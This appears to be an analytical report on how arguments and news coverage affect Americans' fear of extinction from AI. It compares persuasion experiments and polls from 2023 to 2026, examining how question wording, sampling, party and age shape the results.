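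Both authors also took part in the event, Soares as the speaker and Kestin as the moderator, and Soares leads an organisation that campaigns for a halt to the technology. An independent team would have had less reason to hope for a particular result. Soares and Kestin acknowledge many of the study's weaknesses, and their involvement doesn't mean they reported anything wrongly.

The audience was unusual too, because people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Before it began, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent had agreed with the same statement. People who disliked the talk may also have left without answering again. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if none of them changed their minds, the average rise shrinks from 6.4 points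 to

6.4 × 89 / 129 ≈ 4.4 points.

### Ten arguments and a story about music

Katja Grace and Nathan Young of the research group AI Impacts tested much shorter messages on the American public in 2024. Their write-up, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, describes the work as a small and scrappy poll without careful error checking. About 570 people took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. Each gave a P(doom), the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity go extinct or become "substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a P(doom) again.

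AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the ten real arguments, with replies to each. The "second species" argument, for instance, is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so an AI with still greater abilities would dominate humans. One reply is that elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but do not seem to have dominated them. Grace and Young also wrote an eleventh argument as a control. They introduced it like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

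In the largest round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 per cent, presumably meaning percentage points. With 500 people, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If those who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6 or 7 times in 100, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

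The music argument ranked third from bottom at raising estimates, although people rated it the third most compelling. Studies that only ask people whether a message is persuasive may therefore not show whether it changes their estimates. People also moved more in both directions when they answered with a slider, probably because they could not find their earlier position again. Some of the movement at Harvard may also have been accidental, though that is less likely when people choose from seven ranges.

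The arguments that raised estimates the most were about familiar human failings, such as that AI might give some people the power to bring about a future others would consider catastrophic, or that it could help people develop other dangerous technologies. Arguments about AI as a hostile new agent raised estimates less. The exact order means little, though, because there were only about 45 people for each argument.

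The appeal to expert opinion did worst. Participants read that typical members of expert groups often gave extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial probability, such as 5 per cent. Participants' own initial estimates had a median of 11 per cent and a mean of 24 per cent, so a commenter on the post suggested that many people had moved down towards the experts' figure. If so, an expert's estimate can reassure people who thought the risk was higher, even when the expert offers it as a warning.

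Counterarguments seemed to reverse the result. In the first round, with 40 participants, Grace and Young listed replies under each argument, and 21 people then lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 80 times. After the researchers removed the replies, estimates rose overall. But they did not randomly assign who saw the replies, so another difference between the rounds might explain the change. The Harvard audience's estimates rose even though it also heard objections, but Soares was on stage to answer them.

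### Warnings read by experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested longer readings on people who work in AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. Each read one of four texts, chosen at random. In one, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why AI might not do what people want. In another, the engineer Bill Joy warned about powerful technologies in general, and in a third, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described a dramatic near future. The fourth, a WIRED magazine article about preventing malicious use of AI, did not discuss existential risk and served as the baseline.

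Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements from 1 to 5, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Concern increased slightly, but not by enough to show that the readings had any effect. Russell's text got the best reception. Some readers objected to extrapolating trends, and one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field suggests that experts hold settled views of AI and find it hard to change them. That may be true, and it fits the weak reaction of the self-described experts at Harvard. But his experiment was too small to tell. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 for each text if they were evenly divided. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.19, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups' final answers would be about

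1.96 × 1.19 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.7 points.

Comparing each person's answers before and after would narrow the margin of error, but probably not enough to detect an effect as small as the quarter of a point Hoes and Gilardi found. Field's result would look much the same whether experts are as open to persuasion as anyone else or not open at all.

### Content, wording and real events

Describing software as if it were a person made little or no difference to readers' opinions in an experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Critics often blame such language for alarm about AI. Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues gave 718 American volunteers from Prolific neutral texts about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without such language. One version said that nobody understands how the models "think",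 and the other that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The result suggests that CBS's claim that an OpenAI model "went rogue" may have mattered less than the news of the break-in itself, although the experiment did not test anything so dramatic.

Another 97 people read three real articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing could make it safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors. A factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive for the fear that people could lose control of AI, which is the measure closest to extinction.

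The change in views about society is the most trustworthy of these results because it comes from asking the same question twice. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, which may explain some of the change, or lack of it. They also calculated these results only from before-and-after answers, without comparing them with answers from people who read the neutral texts. They excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, so the remaining participants had read far more carefully than most people who see a headline about extinction.

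Campaigners instead look for messages that lead people to support regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children were the strongest themes and existential risk was the weakest in every group. This is consistent with the experiments in which warnings increased fear of catastrophe, because people can believe in a risk without having it much on their minds. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* objects to organisations that survey people to find whatever will turn them against AI. Such tests do favour messages that work, whether or not they are true.

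Real events may persuade people more than arguments do. The consultancy Engagious held focus groups on AI messages in the summer of 2026, and many participants at first treated catastrophic risks as implausible scaremongering. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes the second round, in which the consultants replaced references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and the warnings became noticeably more persuasive. Dropping the references to the three businessmen may also have helped, however, and focus groups are small, with participants who influence one another. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with experiments from 2024, because nobody could point to such a case then.

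### One reading and months of coverage

None of these researchers reports questioning participants again days or weeks later. Field acknowledges not studying longer-term effects, as do Hou and colleagues. Whether the effects last matters a great deal for using them to predict the influence of news coverage.

Suppose that one story raises concern by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, that a person reads one such story every week, and that a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives from each week to the next. After many weeks, the total effect approaches

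0.25 / (1 − *r*).

If none of the effect lasts into the next week, coverage never raises concern by more than 0.25 points, however long it continues. The limit is 0.5 points if half the effect lasts, and 2.5 points, more than half the scale, if 90 per cent does. The same experimental result is consistent with almost no long-term effect and with a very large one. The larger figures are probably too high, because the model gives the tenth warning the same effect as the first, when people may have grown used to warnings or stopped reading them.

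Outside an experiment, people also choose what to read, hear opposing views and talk to friends. Someone who reads a warning about extinction may read the next day that such warnings are a marketing stunt. Months of coverage may also change how important people think the issue is, as well as what they believe about it.

Earlier coverage also affects the experiments. When Hoes and Gilardi began theirs in February 2024, ChatGPT had been in the American news for more than a year, and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had been public for eight months. Many people in the control group had presumably seen such warnings before. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, and the first warnings people read may have affected them much more.

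## American polls on whether AI threatens humanity, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 polls, the share of Americans who saw AI as a danger to human existence ranged from 4 to 76 per cent. The first large poll came in early April, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI research. YouGov, an online polling company, asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Later that month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, and about 4 per cent chose AI.

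In May, 61 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, and 70 per cent of American voters agreed with it when AIPI later polled them. AIPI also found that 76 per cent of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

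The newer results are nearly as far apart. In October 2025, 53 per cent of adults told Yahoo and YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025). In June 2026, 27 per cent of voters in Jain's poll for The Argument thought extinction likely. A mid-September poll for Politico found that most Americans saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73 per cent were concerned for human survival. But in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, only 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

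The table sets out what people were answering. Quotation marks show a pollster's own words, and the other entries follow published summaries.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Answers counted | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults, online | How concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | Very or somewhat concerned | 46 |
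| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens, opt-in panel | Much the same, after a question on how likely it was | Very or somewhat concerned | 46 |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 adults, online volunteers | Most likely cause of human extinction | AI, as the only choice | 4 |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Same | How likely AI is to cause extinction within 10 years | Moderately likely or more | 9 |
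| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Same | The same within 50 years | Moderately likely or more | 22 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | Americans | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | Believe it could | 61 |
| AIPI | 2023 | Voters | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Agree | 70 |
| AIPI | 2023 | Voters | Whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | Believe it could | 76 |
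| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults, online | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | Very or somewhat likely | 53 |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27 |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63 |
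| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | 1,202 adults, random telephone sample | How concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults, randomly recruited panel | How great the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | High risk | 33 |

### What the questions of 2023 measured

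Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents could take "concerned" in YouGov's question to refer to how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt about it.

People also complained about the order of the questions in YouGov's first poll. Just before asking about extinction, YouGov had mentioned the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". For the second poll, YouGov moved the letter to a later question, added eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. Ten per cent said so, and YouGov did not ask them how concerned they were. The result was again 46 per cent. The earlier questions therefore probably did not inflate the first figure much, but YouGov made all the changes at once, so some of their effects may have cancelled out. For example, listing AI alongside nuclear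 weapons might have made it seem more dangerous.

AI ranked fifth of the nine causes. About 66 per cent of people were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, and the same share were concerned about a world war, 53 per cent about a pandemic and 52 per cent about climate change. Fewer people were concerned about an act of God (42 per cent), an asteroid (37), a worldwide inability to have children (31) or an alien invasion (25) than about AI. Since a quarter of people said they were concerned about aliens, some of the concern about AI probably reflects a general willingness to say yes.

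The second poll contains better evidence of this. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43 per cent were concerned. When it asked about nuclear weapons as a cause, 66 per cent were. At least 23 per cent of respondents therefore expressed concern that nuclear weapons would end humanity without having expressed concern that humanity would end, even though the first concern implies the second. YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. In YouGov's separate survey on technology, 41 per cent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, no higher than its figures for AI alone.

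Rethink Priorities' 4 per cent, by contrast, may understate how many people take the risk from AI very seriously, because respondents could choose only one cause, and 42 per cent chose nuclear war. Someone who put the risk from nuclear war at 30 per cent and from AI at 29 per cent would have been counted only under nuclear war, as would someone who feared nuclear war but thought AI harmless. When YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes from a longer list, 16 per cent included robots or AI.

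Rethink Priorities' questions about likelihood are more informative because they set a time limit. About 9 per cent of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50. In YouGov's second poll, which set no limit, 44 per cent called it very or somewhat likely. Some of that gap must come from people who were thinking of the distant future. The answer options may explain some of the rest, since Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely", and some people who chose it could have answered "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll.

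People might also hide an opinion that could make them look foolish. To check this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of the public thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years. The average guess was 18 per cent and the median 13, while 9 per cent of respondents said they thought so themselves. A few people may have attributed to others a fear they would not admit to, or respondents may have guessed wrong.

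Reuters used "threaten civilization" and "put the future of humanity at risk" almost interchangeably, though many people could survive the collapse of civilisation. A bigger reason for the high figure is probably the word "could". Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying civilisation can truthfully say that it could. In its question about a threat to the human race, AIPI asked about what could "eventually" happen, which made it even easier to agree.

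### Agreeing with the Statement on AI Risk

The Statement on AI Risk was designed to attract broad agreement among experts, and it works similarly when pollsters put it to voters. It recommends reducing a risk without claiming that the risk is large. A voter can agree because extinction is likely, because even a tiny chance of it deserves attention, or because reducing risks sounds sensible. The statement also doesn't say what governments should do or give up, so voters can agree without accepting any particular policy or sacrifice.

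This makes the 70 per cent figure compatible with Rethink Priorities' much lower estimates of how many people expect extinction, but poor evidence of how frightened voters were. Agreement bias may have raised it further, since AIPI asked people to react to a single statement, and few would want to seem opposed to preventing extinction. Still, the result shows that most voters were willing to place the subject beside pandemics and nuclear war, although many politicians had treated it as science fiction.

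A harder test would be to ask voters to choose between reducing the risk of extinction and something else they value, such as cheaper electricity or faster medical research. Voters who care a great deal would then answer differently from those who are just being agreeable.

### Why the newer polls disagree

Yahoo and YouGov asked about several possible futures, and most people called nearly all of them likely. As well as the 53 per cent who thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Another 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. These last two groups must overlap by at least

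61 + 63 − 100 = 24 per cent of respondents.

The two predictions don't strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile. Many people probably used "somewhat likely" to mean "could well happen", and answered each item without comparing it with the others. If so, the 53 per cent measures how many people find it believable that AI will destroy humanity, rather than how many expect it.

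Respondents may also have known little about AI. In March 2026, 53 per cent of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew just some or hardly anything about it, compared with 51 per cent a year earlier. People without a settled opinion tend to be influenced more by a question's wording.

The Argument's 27 per cent is about half of Yahoo's figure, although both polls asked what was likely. "Destroy humanity" could include the ruin of civilisation, while extinction means nobody survives. The Argument also polled registered voters, who are older on average than all adults, and older people worry less about extinction from AI. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the whole gap, so the answer options or the surrounding questions may have mattered too.

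The Politico and ABC results are quite close, although they appear to conflict. Politico's 63 per cent, a total that Kommersant's *Politico* also gives, combines the 17 per cent who called the risk almost certain, the 20 per cent who called it significant and the 26 per cent who called it moderate. Without the moderate group, the total is 37 per cent, 4 points above the share who told ABC that the risk was high. Both polls therefore suggest that roughly a third of Americans see a serious risk of extinction or something like it.

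The 17 per cent is harder to interpret. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that these people believe AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity". According to The Express Tribune, however, Politico asked about the risk that AI *could* destroy humanity. Some respondents may have meant that AI will almost certainly become powerful enough to do so, an ambiguity also found in the headlines about Hubinger's estimate. It would be surprising if one American in six thought destruction almost certain and carried on much as before.

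Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is well above the 45 per cent that YouGov (2026) found between 31 March and 2 April, though both asked how concerned people were. The warnings of September might seem to explain the 28-point difference, but there are simpler explanations. YouGov offered a "not sure" answer, and 18 per cent took it. Only about 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among people who did give one, the shares concerned were

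YouGov: 45 / (45 + 22 + 16) ≈ 54 per cent, and

Quinnipiac: 73 / (73 + 25) ≈ 74 per cent.

This reduces the gap from 28 points to about 20. The correction is rough because people who choose "not sure" might lean towards less concern if pressed. Most of the remaining gap could come from the wording, because YouGov asked whether AI *will cause* the end of the human race and Quinnipiac asked whether future systems *could potentially threaten* survival. Quinnipiac's result is close to the 76 per cent that AIPI found in 2023 with similarly weak wording. Someone comparing only those two polls might conclude that fear of extinction had fallen slightly in three years.

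### What repeated questions show

The safest way to measure a change in opinion is to ask similar samples the same question at different times. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare because most surveys measure opinion at only one point in time. But YouGov has repeated its question about the end of the human race, and other pollsters have repeated broader questions about AI.

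| Repeated question | 2023 | In between | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April) | 36% (late 2024) | 45% (March–April) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 50% (2025) | 52% (June) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% (2025) | 39% |

The 36 per cent figure comes from a YouGov poll of 1,110 adates between 27 November and 3 December 2024, reported by MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) later found that concern had risen again since March 2025. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points. If the late 2024 poll had about the same margin, the margin of error for the difference between the two is about 5.4 points, so the nine-point rise and the earlier ten-point fall are both probably more than chance.

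The context of the question varied: in the first poll of 2023 it was the third of three questions, while in 2026 it came at the end of a long list of published questions about AI, including many about possible harms. This may not matter much, since YouGov's second poll in 2023 changed the context considerably and got the same result. All the YouGov samples are opt-in, but repeated polls using the same kind of panel are more useful for measuring change than for measuring the exact level, provided its volunteers haven't changed much.

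Gallup (2026) found a similar fall and recovery in the belief that AI does more harm than good, but Pew Research Center (2026) did not find this pattern in its own surveys. The share of Pew's respondents who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, coinciding with the arrival of ChatGPT, and has since stayed within two points of the 2023 figure. Pew asks about AI "in daily life", so its question measures everyday unease better than fear of extinction.

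On all three questions, opinion in 2026 was almost the same as in 2023, although AI had become far more capable and millions more people had used it. Perhaps ChatGPT and the pause letter initially shocked people into thinking about extinction, familiarity calmed them for a while, and newer developments then revived the fear. The polls are consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it, and the Pew results give it little support.

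Concern can also change in smaller groups while the national average stays flat. Pew found that most of the increase among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, while concern among younger adults has continued to rise. People under 30 make up roughly a fifth of American adults, so a ten-point rise among them would add only about two points to the national figure.

In 2026, 1,241 people answered both the February–March and June–July surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42 to 39 per cent, a change well within the margin of error. Nearly all of the second survey took place before the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in, so opinion of AI in general was not already changing sharply before the events of the summer.

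### Did the September warnings change opinion?

To answer this properly, a pollster would need to have asked the same survival question shortly before and shortly after Coxon resigned on 8 September. The published reports of the Politico, Quinnipiac and ABC polls give no earlier figures for their survival questions, though Quinnipiac and ABC compare some other answers with the spring. YouGov has asked its question for long enough, but its spring 2026 poll came five months too early to serve as more than a baseline.

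The repeated question closest to the event asked about AI's general effect. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* calls this the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. If the August sample was the same size, the margin on the change, before any allowance for weighting, is

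1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 1277 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1277) ≈ 3.8 points.

The true change could have been between a fall of about 1 point and a rise of about 7. Quinnipiac reported in March that views of AI were souring, but in September it found little change in the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

These results make a very large shift in general attitudes unlikely. They don't rule out a shift in beliefs about extinction, because a person who already thought AI was bad for society could become much more afraid of it without changing either answer. In the 2024 experiments, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of catastrophic risk by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. An effect of that size would be hard to see in polls like these.

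In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so a lack of attention isn't the obvious explanation for the small changes. Many of them may have doubted the warnings. About half of Politico's respondents thought the industry leaders who said AI could kill humanity really believed it, while 26 per cent thought the leaders were trying to make their products look more powerful or important.

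The best available check would be for YouGov to repeat its question now. With the same margin of error, a result above about 50 per cent would be a clear increase since the spring, though the July break-in could still be the cause.

### How much the threat matters to people

Fewer Americans worry about extinction than about most other possible effects of AI. In the ABC poll, 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 73 per cent for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent for the loss of many jobs, 62 per cent for people becoming unable to make decisions without AI, and 54 per cent for greater economic inequality. In YouGov's survey of spring 2026, 18 per cent were *very* concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63 per cent for misleading fake videos and audio and 45 per cent for the replacement of jobs.

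People may also express concern to a pollster about something they seldom think about. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72 per cent answered only a little or not at all. Those who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry. Expecting extinction within 50 years was less closely linked to worry, even though extinction would be much worse than most other harms. Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may think more about dangers they can do something about.

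This helps to explain why only 6 per cent of The Argument's voters put AI among their top two issues while 27 per cent thought it likely to cause extinction. But Jain and his colleagues think AI could quickly become more important politically. Jain compares it with the Supreme Court's decision to end the national right to abortion. Polls had shown that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it may take a crisis to make voters care about AI. The poll also found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing. Those two industries already use AI most, as one would expect if people react to effects they can see.

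Opinion about data centres offers stronger support for this idea. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to building them nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months, while the same people's view of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Data centres can make noise and raise electricity bills, which gives people local reasons to object, so the rise may have nothing to do with fear of AI itself.

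The Argument ran its poll before the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings, so its figure of 6 per cent may now be too low. Voters can also care a good deal about an issue and still rank it fifth.

### Differences by party

Whether Democrats or Republicans appear more worried depends on the question.

| Poll | Answer counted | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the human race | 75 | 78 |
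| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI is the likeliest cause of extinction | 3 | 6 |
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes | 12 | 18 |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk | 70 (Harris voters) | 60 (Trump voters) |
| ABC, October 2026 | High risk of extinction | 40 | 24 |

Republicans are more likely than Democrats to pick AI when people have to rank it against other dangers, largely because many Democrats pick climate change. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 56 per cent of Democrats and 12 per cent of Republicans named climate change as one of the likeliest causes of extinction, and 35 per cent of Democrats named a pandemic, against 19 per cent of Republicans. This left Democrats who thought AI dangerous with fewer choices to use on it. The six-point difference on AI could also be chance, since the sample had only 406 Democrats and 286 Republicans, though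 Rethink Priorities found a difference in the same direction.

In the 2026 polls that asked people to rate AI by itself, Democrats were clearly more worried than Republicans. The gap on ABC's extinction question was 16 points. Its margin of error would be about 6 or 7 points even if ABC asked only half its sample, as it did with several questions, and about 400 of those people belonged to each party. Republicans also saw less risk of other harms. For example, 36 per cent expected a high risk of greater inequality, compared with 66 per cent of Democrats. Their lower figure for extinction may therefore be part of a generally more favourable view of AI.

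Some Republicans may have followed Trump, who called the warnings a hoax and has promoted rapid AI development. The nearly equal figures for Republicans and Democrats in AIPI's 2023 poll would fit that explanation, but AIPI asked about a much weaker claim, which almost everyone could accept. No pollster has shown a partisan gap opening on the same question about extinction.

The gap is also smaller than on many political issues. According to The Blaze, 17 per cent of both Harris and Trump voters called the risk almost certain. Its figures for the three levels of risk add up to 72 per cent for Harris voters, while The Express Tribune gives 70, a difference probably too large to be due to rounding alone. Unlike the president, a clear majority of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News, which polled 2,051 adults with YouGov on 16–18 September, concluded that views of AI did not closely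 follow party or age. It found a clearer division between people who expected AI to take jobs and those who didn't.

### Differences by age

Younger people have been more worried in most of the polls that asked specifically about extinction. In YouGov's second poll of 2023, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. In 2025, 21 per cent of the younger group and 11 per cent of the older group put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. Rethink Priorities also found that the share of people who thought extinction from AI was at all likely fell with age.

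Part of the age gap concerns extinction in general. In 2023, 62 per cent of adults under 30 and 29 per cent of those over 65 were concerned that the human race might end from any cause, and 30 per cent of the younger group expected it within ten years, against 13 per cent of the older group. But there was no age gap over nuclear weapons or world war, so older Americans evidently don't dismiss every threat to humanity. They may find nuclear war easier to believe in because many of them have lived with the possibility since growing up during the Cold War.

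All of these age figures come from online volunteers, which is a serious limitation because young respondents in opt-in polls are the most likely to give careless or false answers, as the Holocaust question showed. If some of them click "somewhat concerned" at random, the poll will exaggerate the gap. In randomly recruited samples, younger people are also more negative about AI, but the questions were broader. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 per cent of the under-30s and 30 per cent of people aged 65 and over expected AI's effect on the country to be negative. Some of the age gap over extinction is therefore probably real, though it may be smaller than YouGov's 30 points.

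Age may also explain why people who used AI were more worried about extinction in YouGov's second poll of 2023. Of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63 per cent were concerned, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. This is puzzling because in Annenberg's surveys, heavy users had a much better opinion of AI's effect on the country than people who didn't use it. Young people use AI more and worry more about extinction, which could produce YouGov's result even if using AI made nobody more afraid. Regular users may also be more impressed by what AI can do, and so expect both more good and more danger from it.

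## Polls that weigh AI's benefits against its harms, and human misuse against machines acting alone

Pollsters who ask about both AI's benefits and its harms usually ask which are greater. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and then cause a catastrophe may give the same answer as someone who expects neither. The same problem arises when pollsters ask whether people misusing AI or AI acting alone is the bigger danger.

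### Choosing between good and harm

In June 2026, 52 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited. In 2021, when Pew worded the question slightly differently, the shares were 37, 18 and 45 per cent. The "equally" answer fits people who are both very concerned and very excited, but people who feel almost nothing about AI probably choose it too, because Pew offers them no better answer.

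In September 2026, 53 per cent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll, which offered no middle answer, expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 per cent expected more good. The split was 44 to 38 in April 2025 and 55 to 34 in March 2026. Between those two polls, the share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, while the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent. Much of the increase in pessimism may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion.

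In 2023 Quinnipiac offered a much starker pair of answers. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reports that 54 per cent of Americans thought AI would threaten humanity and 31 per cent thought it would help. Quinnipiac's analyst described the choice as "a force for good or a vehicle of destruction". But a technology can both help and threaten humanity, as nuclear physics has, and many threats never lead to destruction.

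In a 2025 Gallup poll, 49 per cent of respondents called AI "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use to improve their lives, and another 49 per cent called it "very different" from earlier technology and a threat to humans and society. Each statement combines a view of how new AI is with a view of whether it is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI is a normal technology but worry about inequality and concentrated power, would agree with half of each. So would someone who thinks AI is unlike any earlier technology and will improve people's lives. The even split therefore doesn't show that half the public expects harm, and it is hard to compare with any other poll.

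Research!America has commissioned yearly surveys on health and science for more than 30 years. Its *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* also describes opinion as leaning towards seeing AI as a risk rather than a benefit. This contrast has the same weakness, since people can see something as both. For example, they accept surgery for its benefits while knowing that it is risky.

### What survives a change of wording

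Max Roser of Our World in Data compared five surveys of randomly selected Americans, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI. Strong opinions were especially one-sided. In the Ipsos survey, 17 per cent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent called it extremely good.

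Similar questions from other surveys help show how wording affects the answers. They come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, the online pollster Civiqs (2025), and an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters reported by The Washington Times (2026). The table uses the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey (2026), not the summer one that Roser chose. The last column combines middle answers, "not sure" and no reply.

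| Poll | What people judged | Negative (%) | Positive (%) | Everything else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, in The Washington Times, early 2026 | Costs against benefits | 57 | 34 | 9 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55 | 34 | 11 |
| Civiqs, August 2025 | Generally a bad or good thing | 44 | 35 | 21 |
| Civiqs, August 2025 | Impact on the world | 49 | 18 | 33 |
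| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Concerned or excited | 52 | 9 | 39 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Effect on the country over ten years | 42 | 17 | 41 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Impact on society over 20 years | 40 | 16 | 44 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Impact on oneself over 20 years | 31 | 23 | 46 |
| Gallup, May 2026 | More harm or more good | 39 | 9 | 52 |
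| Ipsos, 2026 | Impact on society today | 35 | 10 | 55 |

Negative answers lead in every row, by 8 to 43 points. The positive share is about a third in polls where nearly everyone takes a side, and no more than 23 per cent where a third or more do not. Answers can also differ widely with the question, even among the same people. In the Civiqs survey, 35 per cent called AI a good thing, but only 18 per cent said it was having a positive impact on the world.

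Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about harm and good, so they are the easiest to compare. Suppose that their results differ only because Gallup offered a middle answer. Of the 52 per cent who chose it, the number who would have switched to each side in Quinnipiac's poll is

good: 34 − 9 = 25 points, and

harm: 55 − 39 = 16 points.

The remaining 11 percentage points would be people with no opinion. This suggests that people in the middle lean slightly towards good. The estimate is rough because Quinnipiac asked only about day-to-day life and interviewed people by telephone, while Gallup used a web survey.

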